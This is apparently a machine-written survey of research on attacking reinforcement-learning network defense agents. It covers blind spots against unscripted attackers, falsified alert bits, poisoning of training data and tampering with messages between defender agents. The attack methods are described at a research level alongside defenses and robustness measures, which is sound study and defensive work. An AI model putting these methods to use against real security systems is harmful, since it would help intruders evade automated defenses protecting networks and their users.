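# Adversarial exploitation of learned network defense agents

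## What is a learned network defender, and what counts as exploiting it?

A learned network defender is a program that watches a computer network for intruders and responds to them without waiting for a human. Its developers train it against simulated intrusions instead of writing its responses by hand. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Security teams already automate part of this work with playbooks, fixed scripts that isolate or reimage a machine when a known signature appears. A learned defender should also handle cases nobody scripted, but the evidence that it can comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement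 learning.

An attacker can target a learned network defender as well as the network it guards. The attacker might feed the defender false readings, corrupt the experience it learns from, or find a sequence of moves it handles badly. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2018. They call the defender the blue agent and the attacker the red agent. Green agents stand in for ordinary users, whose harmless activity the defender has to tell apart from an attack.

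### One step of a simulated intrusion

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes CAGE 2, a public competition task in which a defender protects a small company network. At each step the defender receives 52 bits, four for each machine (*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, 2023). Some bits flag suspicious activity on a machine, and others show the level of access the attacker seems to have there. Neither signal is reliable, because green agents set off false alarms and some intrusions raise no alarm.

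The defender then picks one of 145 actions. Suppose the bits for one server suggest a break-in. The defender can analyze the server, which gives a closer look but leaves the intruder in place. It can set up a decoy service to slow the attacker down. It can remove the intruder, which works only if the intruder has not yet gained root access (full administrative control). Or it can restore the server to a clean state, which works even against root access but disrupts whatever the machine was doing.

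After the action comes the reward. Kiely and colleagues give it as a formula:

r = −0.1(h − 1) − v − b − 10m

Here h is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker has root access and v is the number of servers. b is 1 if the defender has just restored something, and m is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server, which the factory behind this network depends on. The formula subtracts 1 because the attacker starts with one user machine that the defender can never take back.

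The size of each penalty affects what a defender learns. The defender loses 1 point for every step an intruder has root access on a server, but only 0.1 points a step on an ordinary machine. Restoring either machine carries a 1-point penalty, which the defender recovers after one step on a server and ten steps on an ordinary machine. A defender can therefore have good reason to leave a minor intrusion alone for a while, though whether that is wise depends on what the attacker does next.

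### Policy, return and training

A defender's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In these systems it is usually a neural network that takes in the observed bits and outputs a probability for each available action. The return is the total reward over one episode, which is one complete simulated intrusion. In CAGE 2 the highest possible return is zero, so returns closer to zero are better. A return of zero would mean that the attacker gained nothing beyond its first machine and the defender never restored anything.

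The defender sees only alerts, not the true state of the network, a condition called partial observability. A user's clumsy but innocent behavior and an intruder's scan can produce the same alert bits, and a policy based only on the current bits has to treat both alike.

Training is large-scale trial and error. The developers run many episodes, check which actions came before better returns than expected, adjust the neural network's weights to make those actions more probable, and repeat. Most CAGE 2 entrants used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. Training happens in simulation because running episodes on virtual machines takes too long. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment on a small network of virtual machines in which one episode took 20 to 30 minutes, a pace at which a million episodes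 would take years.

In compact notation, which roughly follows Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, let s be the true state of the network, o the observation, a the defender's action and r the reward. The policy π draws an action from π(a | o). The simulator then draws the next state s′ from T(s′ | s, a, c) and the next observation from O(o | s′, a). Training looks for the π that maximizes the expected return

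J(π, c) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where T in the subscript is the length of the episode. (Some researchers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that early losses count for more.)

The variable c stands for the attacker's code. In the usual setup, the attacker is a fixed part of the environment rather than a player, and training tunes π to one c or a handful of them. The same π can have a very different J under a different c.

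### CybORG, CAGE 2, CAGE 4 and CyberWheel

Much of the evidence comes from CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, an open-source simulator. The CAGE challenges are competitions that run on it.

CAGE 2 has one defender and three subnets. The first subnet holds user machines, the second holds supporting servers, and the third holds the operational server. The attacker follows a fixed sequence: discover the machines on a subnet, discover the services on one of them, exploit a weakness, escalate to root access, and finally disrupt the operational server. Two scripted attackers do this differently. B-line starts with full information about the network and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts with no information about the layout and tries to gain privileged access on every machine in a subnet before moving on. A third script does nothing, to test whether the defender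 can recognize a network that isn't under attack.

Learning clearly helps against these opponents. Wolk and colleagues reproduce the organizers' figures for 100 steps against B-line, in which a defender that does nothing gets a return of −1134 and a plain PPO defender gets −30. Their own best entry, a vote among many separately trained policies, reached −11.5. They also trained a defender with noise-free observations and knowledge of which attacker it faced. Summed over both attackers and three episode lengths, it scored −54.7, against −57.1 for the voting defender, which had neither advantage. So noisy alerts lowered the best defenders' scores only slightly, at least while the attackers followed their scripts. The exact figures deserve some caution because *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the simulator, including an inconsistent reward calculation.

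CAGE 4 is a bigger task with a team of five defenders. The organizers' paper, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), explains that they used a team because a single agent scales poorly to a large enterprise network. Two field networks each have two security zones, with one defender per zone, and a fifth defender covers the headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) notes that the attacker always keeps a foothold there. New red agents can appear elsewhere when a green agent opens a phishing email. Each defender sees only its own part of the network, but all five share one reward.

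The CAGE 4 attacker is a finite-state machine. It chooses a machine to act on, checks how far it has got there, and draws its next action from a table of fixed probabilities, which Rice and colleagues list. The defenders can remove it from a machine, but they cannot change these probabilities. On a machine that it has scanned but not entered, in a subnet it has not yet searched, it tries an exploit half of the time and otherwise keeps gathering information. If it has root access to a machine in such a subnet, it keeps exploring half of the time, disrupts operations a quarter of the time and degrades services a quarter of the time.

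An episode lasts 500 steps. The defenders lose points when green agents cannot do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a disruption. They also lose points for ordering a restore, including some restores that the simulator never carries out. Two CAGE 4 defenders have public code and trained weights, so most comparisons use one or both. KEEP, which treats the network as a graph, has a published return of −193.68. H-MARL Expert, a hierarchy of policies, has a published return of −129.53. Rice and colleagues reran both and got −191.34 and −131.34, close enough to confirm the published figures.

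CyberWheel is a separate simulator with a single defender. Researchers define its routers, subnets and machines in a configuration file, along with the actions, rewards and observations of the attacker and defender. The example network in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) has only one router, three subnets and five machines. CyberWheel's main use here is to check whether a result from CybORG holds in another simulator.

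### Three routes of attack

How much an attacker knows about the policy matters on every route. With white-box access, it can read the policy's weights and compute which input would push the defender towards a bad action. With black-box query access, it cannot read the weights, but it can run the defender, or a copy of it, and watch how it responds. With no access, it has to train its own stand-in defender, work out an attack on that, and hope the attack also works on the real one. Usage varies, and *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) uses "black-box" for the stand-in case.

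**Falsifying observations at run time.** The attacker alters the data on their way from the sensors to the policy, so that an infected machine looks clean or a clean one infected, without changing the policy itself. The attacker must know which changes matter, whether from the policy's weights, from queries or from a stand-in model. It must also control some of the logs, alerts or traffic records that the defender reads, which is harder. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) object in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* that ordinary means such as encryption can protect these records, and that an intruder strong enough to rewrite them would hardly need to fool the defender to get in. This objection is stronger against attacks that rewrite everything at will than against an intruder who controls one machine and can falsify what that machine reports.

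An attacker can **poison the learning process** by tampering with the experience from which the policy learns, and the damage stays in the policy afterwards. Han and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the attacker flips the sign of up to 5% of the rewards, so that good actions look bad. In the other, the attacker reports one clean machine as compromised and one compromised machine as clean at each step. A white-box attacker chooses these machines using the model being trained, while an attacker without access to that model uses a stand-in. The stand-in was only slightly less effective, so keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. Poisoning requires the policy to still be learning within the attacker's reach, and Han and colleagues assume a defender that keeps training after deployment. If the operator freezes the policy before deployment, the attacker would have to get into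 the developer's training setup instead.

**Acting within the network.** The attacker can mislead the defender without forging data, by taking actions open to any intruder that the sensors report accurately. For instance, it can copy files from a compromised machine to another machine, just as an employee would. Molina-Markham and colleagues divide the attacker's problem into two steps: finding an observation that would push the defender towards a bad action, then finding the network actions most likely to produce that observation. They consider this the more realistic threat because the attacker needs to control only the machines it has already compromised.

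The first half of that problem requires knowledge of the policy, but an attacker can also skip it and learn by trial and error which moves work. An attacker policy trained this way against one fixed opponent is called an adversarial policy. The attacker in *Trident* has this kind of query access. It learns from logs and scores of its runs against the live defender, and Masukawa and colleagues bar it from the simulator's hidden state. That is less than white-box access but still generous, because an intruder in a real network cannot start over thousands of times unless it has a copy of the defender to practice on.

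These routes can overlap. In their demonstration, Molina-Markham and colleagues let the attacker make user-like moves in the network while the defender was still learning, which is poisoning through legal moves.

### Best response and exploitability

A good defender can still lose to some attackers, so measuring how exploitable it is requires a standard of comparison. Game theory provides one, and an invented example with two defenders and two attacks illustrates it. The numbers are the defender's expected losses, so lower is better.

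| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 1 | 10 |
| Defender D2 | 8 | 2 |

An attacker who knows that it faces D1 will play A2, and D1 then loses 10. A2 is the best response to D1, meaning the strategy that does best against that fixed opponent. The best response to D2 is A1, against which D2 loses 8. Anyone who tests only against A1 will conclude that D1 is excellent and D2 hopeless, because they never see D1 play against A2.

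The operator can do better than either by choosing between them at random. If it deploys D1 with probability p and D2 otherwise, the expected loss is 8 − 7p against A1 and 2 + 8p against A2. Both equal 5.2 at p = 0.4, so an attacker who knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw gains nothing by switching attacks. The operator cannot guarantee a lower expected loss, because an attacker who plays A1 with probability 8/15 and A2 otherwise inflicts an expected loss of 5.2 on both D1 and D2. This smallest guaranteed expected loss is called the value of the game.

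Exploitability is the gap between a defender's worst case and that value. For D1 it is 10 − 5.2 = 4.8, for D2 it is 8 − 5.2 = 2.8, and for the 40/60 mixture it is zero. In general, with L(D, A) for the expected loss of defender D against attack A,

exploitability(D) = max_A L(D, A) − V, where V = min_D max_A L(D, A)

and the minimum includes random mixtures of defenders. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the same gap in terms of winnings instead of losses, and then average it over both players.

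They also show that ordinary testing can greatly underestimate how exploitable an agent is. They used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature card game. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a near-optimal opponent, but about 2.2 a game, averaged over the two seats, to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The near-optimal opponent was strong, but it was not designed to exploit this agent's particular mistakes.

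In a game that small, a computer can find the exact best response by checking every possible line of play. Nobody can do that for a large game, so the practical substitute is to train an attacker. Once the defender's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the attacker's environment, and finding the best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Training finds only an approximate best response. Against a player that moved at random in Leduc poker, the neural-network version of Timbers and colleagues' method found 86% of the true exploitability. A trained attacker's success is therefore a lower bound on how exploitable the defender is, and a better attacker might succeed where this one fails.

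Network defense games are not strictly zero-sum, which complicates applying the idea to them. As Palmer, Parry and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, a restore takes a point from the defender without giving one to the attacker. They still treat the contest as roughly zero-sum because they assume that a successful attack outweighs everything else. A harder problem is that nobody knows V, the return that the best possible defender could guarantee, for a task the size of CAGE 4. Experiments can still directly measure how far a defender's return falls when it faces a new attacker.

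Such a fall can mean either that the attack is stronger or that the defender has a blind spot, a situation that an attacker can bring about in which the defender does much worse than an available alternative would. If we add to the example a third attack, A3, against which every defender loses 12, D1's loss rises from 1 to 12. That is a bigger rise than A2 causes, but D2 would also lose 12, so A3 is simply a stronger attack. Against A2, D1 loses 10 where D2 would lose 2, so D1 has a blind spot. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to run another defender against the same attacker.

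## Why do defenders trained on scripted attackers have blind spots?

In training, a defender meets only the situations that its own and its attackers' moves produce. B-line takes almost the same route through the CAGE 2 network in every episode, so a defender that trains against B-line alone gets a lot of practice on that route and little anywhere else. The 52 observation bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion patterns (2⁵²). Most could never occur, but coverage is still thin. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained their defenders for 10 million steps, enough to meet at most one pattern in 450 million.

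The policy also outputs actions for observations unlike any in training. The neural network computes the action probabilities using weights tuned for different observations. The resulting action may be sensible, because networks often generalize to similar inputs, but it is untested. A bad action in these situations never lowered the reward during training, so training provided no signal to correct it.

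The reward also discourages preparation for attackers who never appear. A defender that spends a step setting up a decoy on a machine the attacker never visits gives up an action on the attacker's actual route, so its return falls. A policy tuned to the attacker's habits will therefore outscore a more generally cautious one as long as the attacker keeps those habits.

According to Wolk and colleagues, the scripted attacker Meander keeps a list of machines it has exploited and does not exploit them again unless its latest attempt failed. During training against Meander, a defender can therefore safely neglect a machine it has just cleaned, but a human intruder might exploit that machine again. In 2022 they removed this restriction to create RandomMeander and ran it against defenders that had never seen it. The returns below are for 100 steps.

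| Defender | B-line | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −1134 | −972 | −794 |
| Only restores machines | −184 | −193 | −175 |
| Vote among learned policies | −11.5 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander because it wastes turns on machines it already holds, yet five of the six learned defenders did worse against it. The worst affected fell from −22.8 to −37.5. The sixth was already weak against Meander and improved from −57.9 to −42.1. The restore-only defender, a useful control, did better against RandomMeander than against Meander, even though evicting intruders gives RandomMeander the chance to retake machines it has lost. The learned defenders' losses therefore probably reflect their training more than the strength of the attack.

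The ranking of the attackers supports the same conclusion. B-line does the most damage to an undefended network and the least to the voting defender, and RandomMeander does the reverse. Wolk and colleagues link this to how predictable each attacker is. The losses were small in absolute terms, though. The better defenders lost about seven points and still performed far better than every untrained defender.

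*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that a deterministic attacker makes early experiments easier to debug, but warns that training only against attackers whose behavior never changes will probably produce policies that transfer poorly.

### One policy for each known attacker

The winning entry in CAGE 1, the predecessor of CAGE 2, had two specialist policies, one trained against each of the challenge's two attackers, B-line and Meander. A third policy, the controller, chose which specialist should act. Foley and colleagues used this design as the baseline for an improved version. They also tested each specialist against the attacker it had not trained against, over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

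| Specialist | Return against B-line | Return against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1 policy, trained on B-line | −16.8 | −201.1 |
| Improved policy, trained on B-line | −13.0 | −269.6 |
| CAGE 1 policy, trained on Meander | −123.9 | −30.4 |
| Improved policy, trained on Meander | −24.9 | −17.7 |

The specialist that defends best against the B-line attacker does worst against Meander, where it loses 269.6 points. Another available policy loses 17.7 points against Meander, so the specialist's loss reflects a blind spot and not simply a strong attack.

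Training on Meander carried over much better, at least for the improved policy. Foley and colleagues attribute this to Meander's exploration of the network, which forces its opponent to learn a wider range of responses. That can't fully explain the result, because the older policy also trained on Meander and lost 123.9 points to B-line. The improved policy used a deeper neural network. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports a milder asymmetry for a different CAGE 2 defender. It scored −15.9 against B-line after training on Meander, and −20.8, with nearly three times the spread, against Meander after training on B-line.

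Because the specialists are this narrow, the defender depends heavily on its controller. The CAGE 1 controller was itself a learned policy, and after four steps it recognized B-line 76.8% of the time and Meander never. Foley and colleagues recorded the scripts' opening moves and found that Meander scans two different machines within the first four steps, while B-line does not. A hand-written rule based on that difference identified the attacker correctly in every test episode. With the rule and the improved specialists, the defender scored −13.1 against B-line and −17.3 against Meander, compared with −18.5 and −47.6 for the CAGE 1 design.

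The rule is perfect only because it has just two scripts to tell apart. It also chooses a specialist once, at step four, and keeps it for the rest of the episode. The old controller chose again at every step. Over 100 steps it identified Meander correctly only 42.9% of the time, yet when Foley and colleagues paired it with the improved specialists, it scored −21.2 against Meander, not much worse than the rule. Choosing again so often probably limited the damage from each mistake. A controller that commits early lacks this protection, so an attacker that opens like B-line and then spreads like Meander would probably face the wrong specialist until the episode ends. This is an inference, but two experiments tested similar cases.

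### Attackers that depart from the script

Cardiff University's entry, which won CAGE 2, also has a specialist for each script and a hand-written rule for choosing between them. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested it against "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander, which do nothing on a random half of their turns and otherwise follow the script. Against sleepy Meander, the Cardiff defender selected its B-line specialist, and its score became as much as 1,982% worse, even though a slower attacker should be easier to stop.

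Foley and colleagues' rule shows how easily this can happen, though it isn't Cardiff's. Meander needs at least three active turns to scan two machines, one to discover them and one for each scan. If it skips each turn with probability one half, it has a 5/16 chance of getting three or more active turns out of four, so the rule would miss a sleepy Meander at least 11/16 of the time, or about 69%.

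Cardiff's normal return against Meander is −16.6 over 100 steps, so a fall of 1,982% would mean a return of about −346. That is a severe loss, but much smaller than the −972 a defender gets by doing nothing against ordinary Meander. King and colleagues also compared Cardiff's defender with their own, a single graph-based policy trained on both attackers, which did not have the blind spot. It scored about 50% better against sleepy B-line than against the original, and about the same or slightly better against sleepy Meander.

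The other experiment changes the attacker's strategy partway through an episode. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and becomes B-line at a random step between 10 and 30. The idea is that an intruder explores first and heads for the target once it knows the layout. They compared three ways of choosing between a Meander specialist and a B-line specialist:

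- The Cardiff method identifies the attacker in the first three steps and never reconsiders. It scored −32.0.
- A learned detector, which looks at a sliding window of five observations and can change its mind, scored −19.6.
- An oracle that the simulator tells about the switch at the moment it happens scored −17.8.

The Cardiff method fell about 14 points short of the oracle, which is roughly what it lost by committing to its first identification of the attacker. The specialists are unlikely to explain the gap, because the Cardiff defender did slightly better than Potteiger and colleagues' own against unmixed Meander and B-line. Potteiger and colleagues' detector recovered nearly 90% of the gap, but they trained it on labeled examples of these two scripts, so this result doesn't show that it could handle a third.

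Later work stays close to the same scripts. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, predict the attacker's individual actions from successive observations and the defender's last move, but the attackers are still B-line, Meander and a mixture of the two. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) adds versions of B-line and Meander that target different kinds of valuable machine. On CAGE 4, H-MARL Expert outperformed the defenders it was compared with when tested against four scripted attackers, called Default, Aggressive, Stealthy and Impact. A defender that leads such a comparison could still perform much worse against any one variant.

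### What the policies respond to

If a defender's policy depends on an attacker's habits, the inputs it relies on might show how. Foley and colleagues removed one type of information at a time from their specialists and measured the effect. Without the bits that show the attacker's level of access to each machine, the Meander specialist's score fell from −17.7 to −781.2. Without the bits that flag scans, it fell to −44.7. The scan bits mattered much more for one of the two B-line specialists they tried. They also calculated how much each input contributes to the chosen action, and access ranked first and scans second for all the specialists.

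Responding to the attacker's access is reasonable against any opponent, so these policies were not simply relying on an accident of the simulator. Their dependence on scans is more worrying, because a scan is an early warning and the best response to it depends on what the attacker usually does next. A policy could read the right bits and still have learned a response that suits only one script. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it removed information without changing what the attacker did afterwards.

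Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined two open-source CAGE 2 defenders, including Cardiff's, by tracking what happened after each action. The defenders restored compromised machines almost automatically, while most of their attempts to remove an intruder had no effect. A behavior that rarely works can survive training if it loses the defender little reward against the simulator's attackers. However, the study describes what the defenders did and doesn't establish which inputs trigger which action.

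### Attackers with different goals

*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) varies the attacker's goal, whereas the tests described so far vary how the attacker moves. One attacker is a ransomware gang that needs to control 80% of the network, and the other is an advanced persistent threat (APT), a targeted intruder that seeks the data on a single valuable machine. Both can take the same actions. Unlike B-line and Meander, they learn alongside the defender, so the experiment concerns transfer between types of attacker more than memorized scripts.

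Galinkin and colleagues trained four defenders in another simulator, Yawning Titan. One trained against only ransomware, one against only the APT, and two against a random mixture of both. One of the mixed defenders was a single policy, and the other was a hierarchy with a sub-policy for each attacker type. On networks of 50 machines, the mixed defenders did best on average across both attackers, although each had only about half as much practice against either type as the specialist did. The APT specialist did especially badly against ransomware on a measure that discards the best and worst quarters of the results.

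The size of this advantage is hard to judge because all four defenders usually lost. The highest win rate in any pairing was 31%, for the mixed single policy against ransomware, and no defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the APT. Even the APT specialist almost always lost to the APT, which leaves little room to measure how well the other defenders' training transfers. The averages are also sensitive to a few episodes, since a win earns 5,000 points and a loss has no penalty beyond the points deducted for actions. The hierarchy's average score was +383, but it fell to −370 when the best and worst quarters of episodes were excluded.

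### Failing to generalize and being exploited

RandomMeander, the sleepy attackers and RedSwitch have no information about the defender. Their designers made one plausible change and measured the result, which tests whether a policy generalizes. Deliberate exploitation instead searches for the best response to one particular defender. A bad result against a new script shows that the defender's worst case is at least that bad, but a good result does not guarantee that it will withstand other attacks. Wolk and colleagues measured a small drop against RandomMeander, but they say it may mean that a more effective, untried strategy exists.

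Accidental failures and deliberate exploits can share a cause. Sleepy Meander idles at random, which accidentally leads the defender to select the wrong specialist. An attacker that knew the selection rule could cause the same mistake every time through its choice of opening moves. It might not need to know the rule, because training against the fixed defender would reward any opening that led to the wrong specialist.

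## Can an attacker win by falsifying the defender's observations?

An attacker who can edit the defender's alerts can mislead it more directly than one who must search for misleading opening moves, which can take many practice runs. Researchers call such an edit an observation perturbation if the attacker chooses it to make the defender act badly. It can mislead a trained policy at run time or poison one during training. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists observation perturbations among the most studied attacks on reinforcement learning in general, but the main experiments on network defenders tested tampering with training.

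### Small changes to continuous inputs

Researchers first developed the usual run-time methods to fool image classifiers. One of the simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which computes a false observation x′ from the true observation x:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(π(x), a*))

Here a* is the action the policy currently rates highest, and the loss L grows as the policy's output moves away from a*. For each number in the observation, the gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction of change that increases the loss. The method moves every number by the same small amount ε in that direction. Together, thousands of these small changes can make the policy choose a different action. Calculating the gradient requires white-box access to the policy.

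*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on a simulated battlefield commander. The commander is a policy that directs an army in a military adaptation of the video game StarCraft II, using a 256 × 256 image of the map and 287 other numbers. In most tests, the median reward fell steeply even at ε = 0.05. In a scenario where the army had to cross a dry riverbed and attack, its aircraft, which were crucial to winning, finished with 2% of their health at ε = 0.1.

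The attack barely affected one policy, but that policy earned a low reward even without an attack. Dabholkar and colleagues then stopped training another policy when it reached about the same reward, and the attack barely affected that one either. Both policies gave nearly the same output for any observation close to the true one, so small changes to the observation rarely changed the action they chose.

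*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) cites a proof that the loss from perturbed observations has an upper bound, which depends on how consistently the policy acts on similar observations. It also cites a proposal to train the worst-case attacker by reinforcement learning, so that it learns which false observations do the most damage over a whole episode.

### Yes-or-no alerts

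Many network defenders read yes-or-no alerts recorded as 0 or 1, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount such as 0.05. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) therefore rule out gradient-based attacks on such readings. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the true reading, and a neural network may respond quite differently to a full flip. A gradient might still suggest which bits to try first, but the attacker has to flip each one and check what the policy does.

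An invented example with two alert bits, one per host, illustrates the search. Each bit is 1 if its host has an alert. The defender estimates each action's value, the return it expects after taking that action, and picks the action with the highest value.

| Reading | Value of "isolate host 1" | Value of "wait" | Defender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true reading | 5 | 0 | Isolate host 1 |
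| (0, 0), alert hidden | −1 | 2 | Wait |
| (1, 1), false alert added | 3 | 1 | Isolate host 1 |

If the attacker can change one bit of the defender's observation, it hides the alert on host 1. This lowers the value of isolating that host from 5 to −1, so the defender waits. Adding a false alert on host 2 would lower that value only to 3, and the defender would still isolate host 1.

The false reading doesn't change the network itself, so the damage depends on the values in the first row. The defender expects 2 points from waiting, but waiting is worth 0, and isolating host 1 would have been worth 5.

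A defender in CAGE 2 reads 52 bits, so there are 52 ways to flip one bit and 1,326 ways to flip two. A computer can check them all almost instantly. The practical limit on the attack is which readings the attacker can falsify, and how many.

Training a policy to act consistently when its input changes slightly protects policies that read images, but this is also harder to use here. A slight change to every pixel does not alter what a picture shows, so developers can safely train a policy to ignore it. But an alert bit may be the only evidence of an intrusion. A defender that acted the same way on (1, 0) and (0, 0) would either isolate host 1 without any alert or ignore a real one.

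### Poisoning a defender during training

In 2018 and 2019, Han and colleagues used this kind of search to poison defenders during training. At each step, the attacker finds the action that the model currently rates highest. It tries flipping the reported state of each machine in turn, from clean to compromised or the reverse, and keeps the flips that lower that action's rating the most. The defender then acts on the false reading and learns from the result. The search tests machines one at a time, so it may miss a combination that would do more harm.

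In a 2018 experiment, Han and colleagues emulated a network of 32 machines and 48 links. The defender read 80 bits, one for the state of each machine and each link, and had to protect a critical server while keeping as many other machines as possible clean and connected to it. One defender used a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which estimates the value of each action, and another used asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which learns the probabilities of actions directly. Without tampering, the DDQN defender preserved 21 machines and the A3C defender 20. When the attacker hid one intrusion and added one false alarm per step, they preserved an average of 3.3 and 4.9 machines, respectively.

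That attacker could read the model and falsify the state of any machine. Han and colleagues then limited the attacker to hiding intrusions on two machines and raising false alarms on two others. This weakened the attack, but the defenders still preserved less than half as many machines as they did without tampering. The attack also remained effective when the attacker falsified observations in only the first three steps of each training episode. Flipping the signs of rewards did much less harm. It delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the defender still learned the best actions.

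The 2019 experiment used a larger network, with 100 machines and 172 links, and a less informed attacker. The defender could see the whole network, while the attacker saw either 34 machines and 46 links or 51 machines and 80 links. The attacker could spread only along links it knew about. Without tampering, the best defense preserved 92 machines against the attacker that saw 34, and 82 against the one that saw 51.

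This attacker chose its false readings by testing them on a surrogate defender, which it trained on the part of the network it could see. At each step, it could hide at most two intrusions and add at most two false alarms, all on a short list of machines. The surrogate was a DDQN, but the false readings also worked against the A3C defender, an effect known as transfer. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker took the critical server in almost every run. The attack generally did more damage when the attacker saw 51 machines, which Han and colleagues attribute to the surrogate resembling the real defender more closely.

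More false readings per step did not always help the attacker. When it could place false alarms on six machines, one false reading of each kind per step did more harm than two. Han and colleagues suggest that using fewer per step let the attacker poison more of the training steps.

Han and colleagues describe the attacker as black-box, but it may have needed more access than that term suggests. To draw up the short lists of machines, they first ran the attack with no restriction on which machines' readings it could falsify, then kept the machines it chose most often. The lists differ between the DDQN and A3C defenders, so an attacker would apparently have to test its false readings on each defender, or on a close copy, before settling on a list.

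### The inversion defense

Han and colleagues first tried a simple remedy in 2018, raising the reward by 5% whenever an action earned a positive reward and had not been chosen at random. They wanted to reinforce the actions that the attacker was trying to suppress. This made training much less vulnerable on the small network but did not work well on the larger one.

The inversion defense, proposed in 2019 as a remedy, reverses the attacker's search. The defender tries flipping the reported state of every machine and keeps the flips that most raise the rating of its preferred action. It then trains on the corrected observation, either alone or together with the original.

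Han and colleagues tested this defense against the strongest version of their attack, which added two false readings of each kind per step. The defense cut the share of runs in which the attacker took the critical server from almost 100% to less than 30% on average. It worked whether the defender assumed one, two or three false readings of each kind, so the defender did not need to know the true number. When there was no tampering, the unnecessary corrections usually did no harm, though in some DDQN runs the defender preserved one fewer machine.

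The main drawback is training time. Han and colleagues report that training slows significantly because the defender has to search all 100 machines at every step, while the attacker searches a short list.

The method also has a logical gap, because the defender cannot know which action was best before the tampering. It starts from the action that looks best on the reading it received. In the two-bit example, suppose it receives the false reading (1, 1). "Isolate host 1" still has the highest value, and removing the alert on host 2 raises that value from 3 to 5, so the defender recovers the true reading. If it receives (0, 0) instead, "wait" has the highest value. The defender then looks for changes that make waiting look even better, so it does not restore the hidden alert. The method should therefore work best when tampering lowers the value of the right action but leaves it ranked first.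 Han and colleagues did not test an attacker that knew about the defense and planned around it.

### Random errors are a weaker test

A defender can tolerate a lot of random error and still be vulnerable to a few well-chosen false readings. Han and colleagues found that their results barely changed as long as the detection system caught at least 75% of intrusions. In preliminary runs, random changes to the readings did less harm than changes chosen by the attacker.

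Deliberate falsification differs from random sensor error partly because an attacker can hide the same alert every time. If a sensor misses 1% of alerts at random and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses the alert on host 1 five times in a row is one in ten billion.

Recent tests of network defenders still use random errors. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) includes a defender trained with false-alert and missed-alert rates of 1% each per attack step. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes the same kind of training. It also estimates that the real false-alert rate on the test network is 3.3% per attack step when simulated users are active, so even ordinary noise may exceed what the defender trained with.

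There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which an attacker chooses false alerts at run time to mislead a trained network defender. The experiments by Han and colleagues make it plausible that such an attack would work, but they measured the effect of training a policy on false data. That may do more lasting damage than showing false data to a policy trained on clean data.

### Messages between defenders

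When several defenders work as a team, an attacker can also falsify the messages they send each other. Messages between defenders could be valuable in a task like CAGE 4, where each defender sees only its own part of the network. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) studied an attacker that has white-box knowledge of the team's policies and intercepts and alters the messages reaching one member. They tested it in navigation, pursuit and traffic games but not in network defense.

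The attacker uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the receiving agent is to small changes in each message's numbers. It alters the messages with the highest sensitivity, and only when that sensitivity exceeds a threshold. It also pushes the agent towards actions that the agent itself rates as bad, because a different action is not necessarily worse.

In a traffic game with up to 20 cars, where each car can only stop or go, changing a car's action did not always hurt the team much. With attacks on about half of the steps, one older method changed the targeted car's action every time, but the team's reward fell only from −28.2 to −29.4. The new method changed the action 99% of the time and reduced the reward to −218.4, presumably because it attacked when the action mattered.

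Standen and colleagues tested their method in thirty scenarios, combining five games, two ways of communicating and three attack frequencies. It had the greatest impact in half of them, where it improved on the older attacks by 42% on average. Some teams did better under attack than without it, so their original policies cannot have been optimal.

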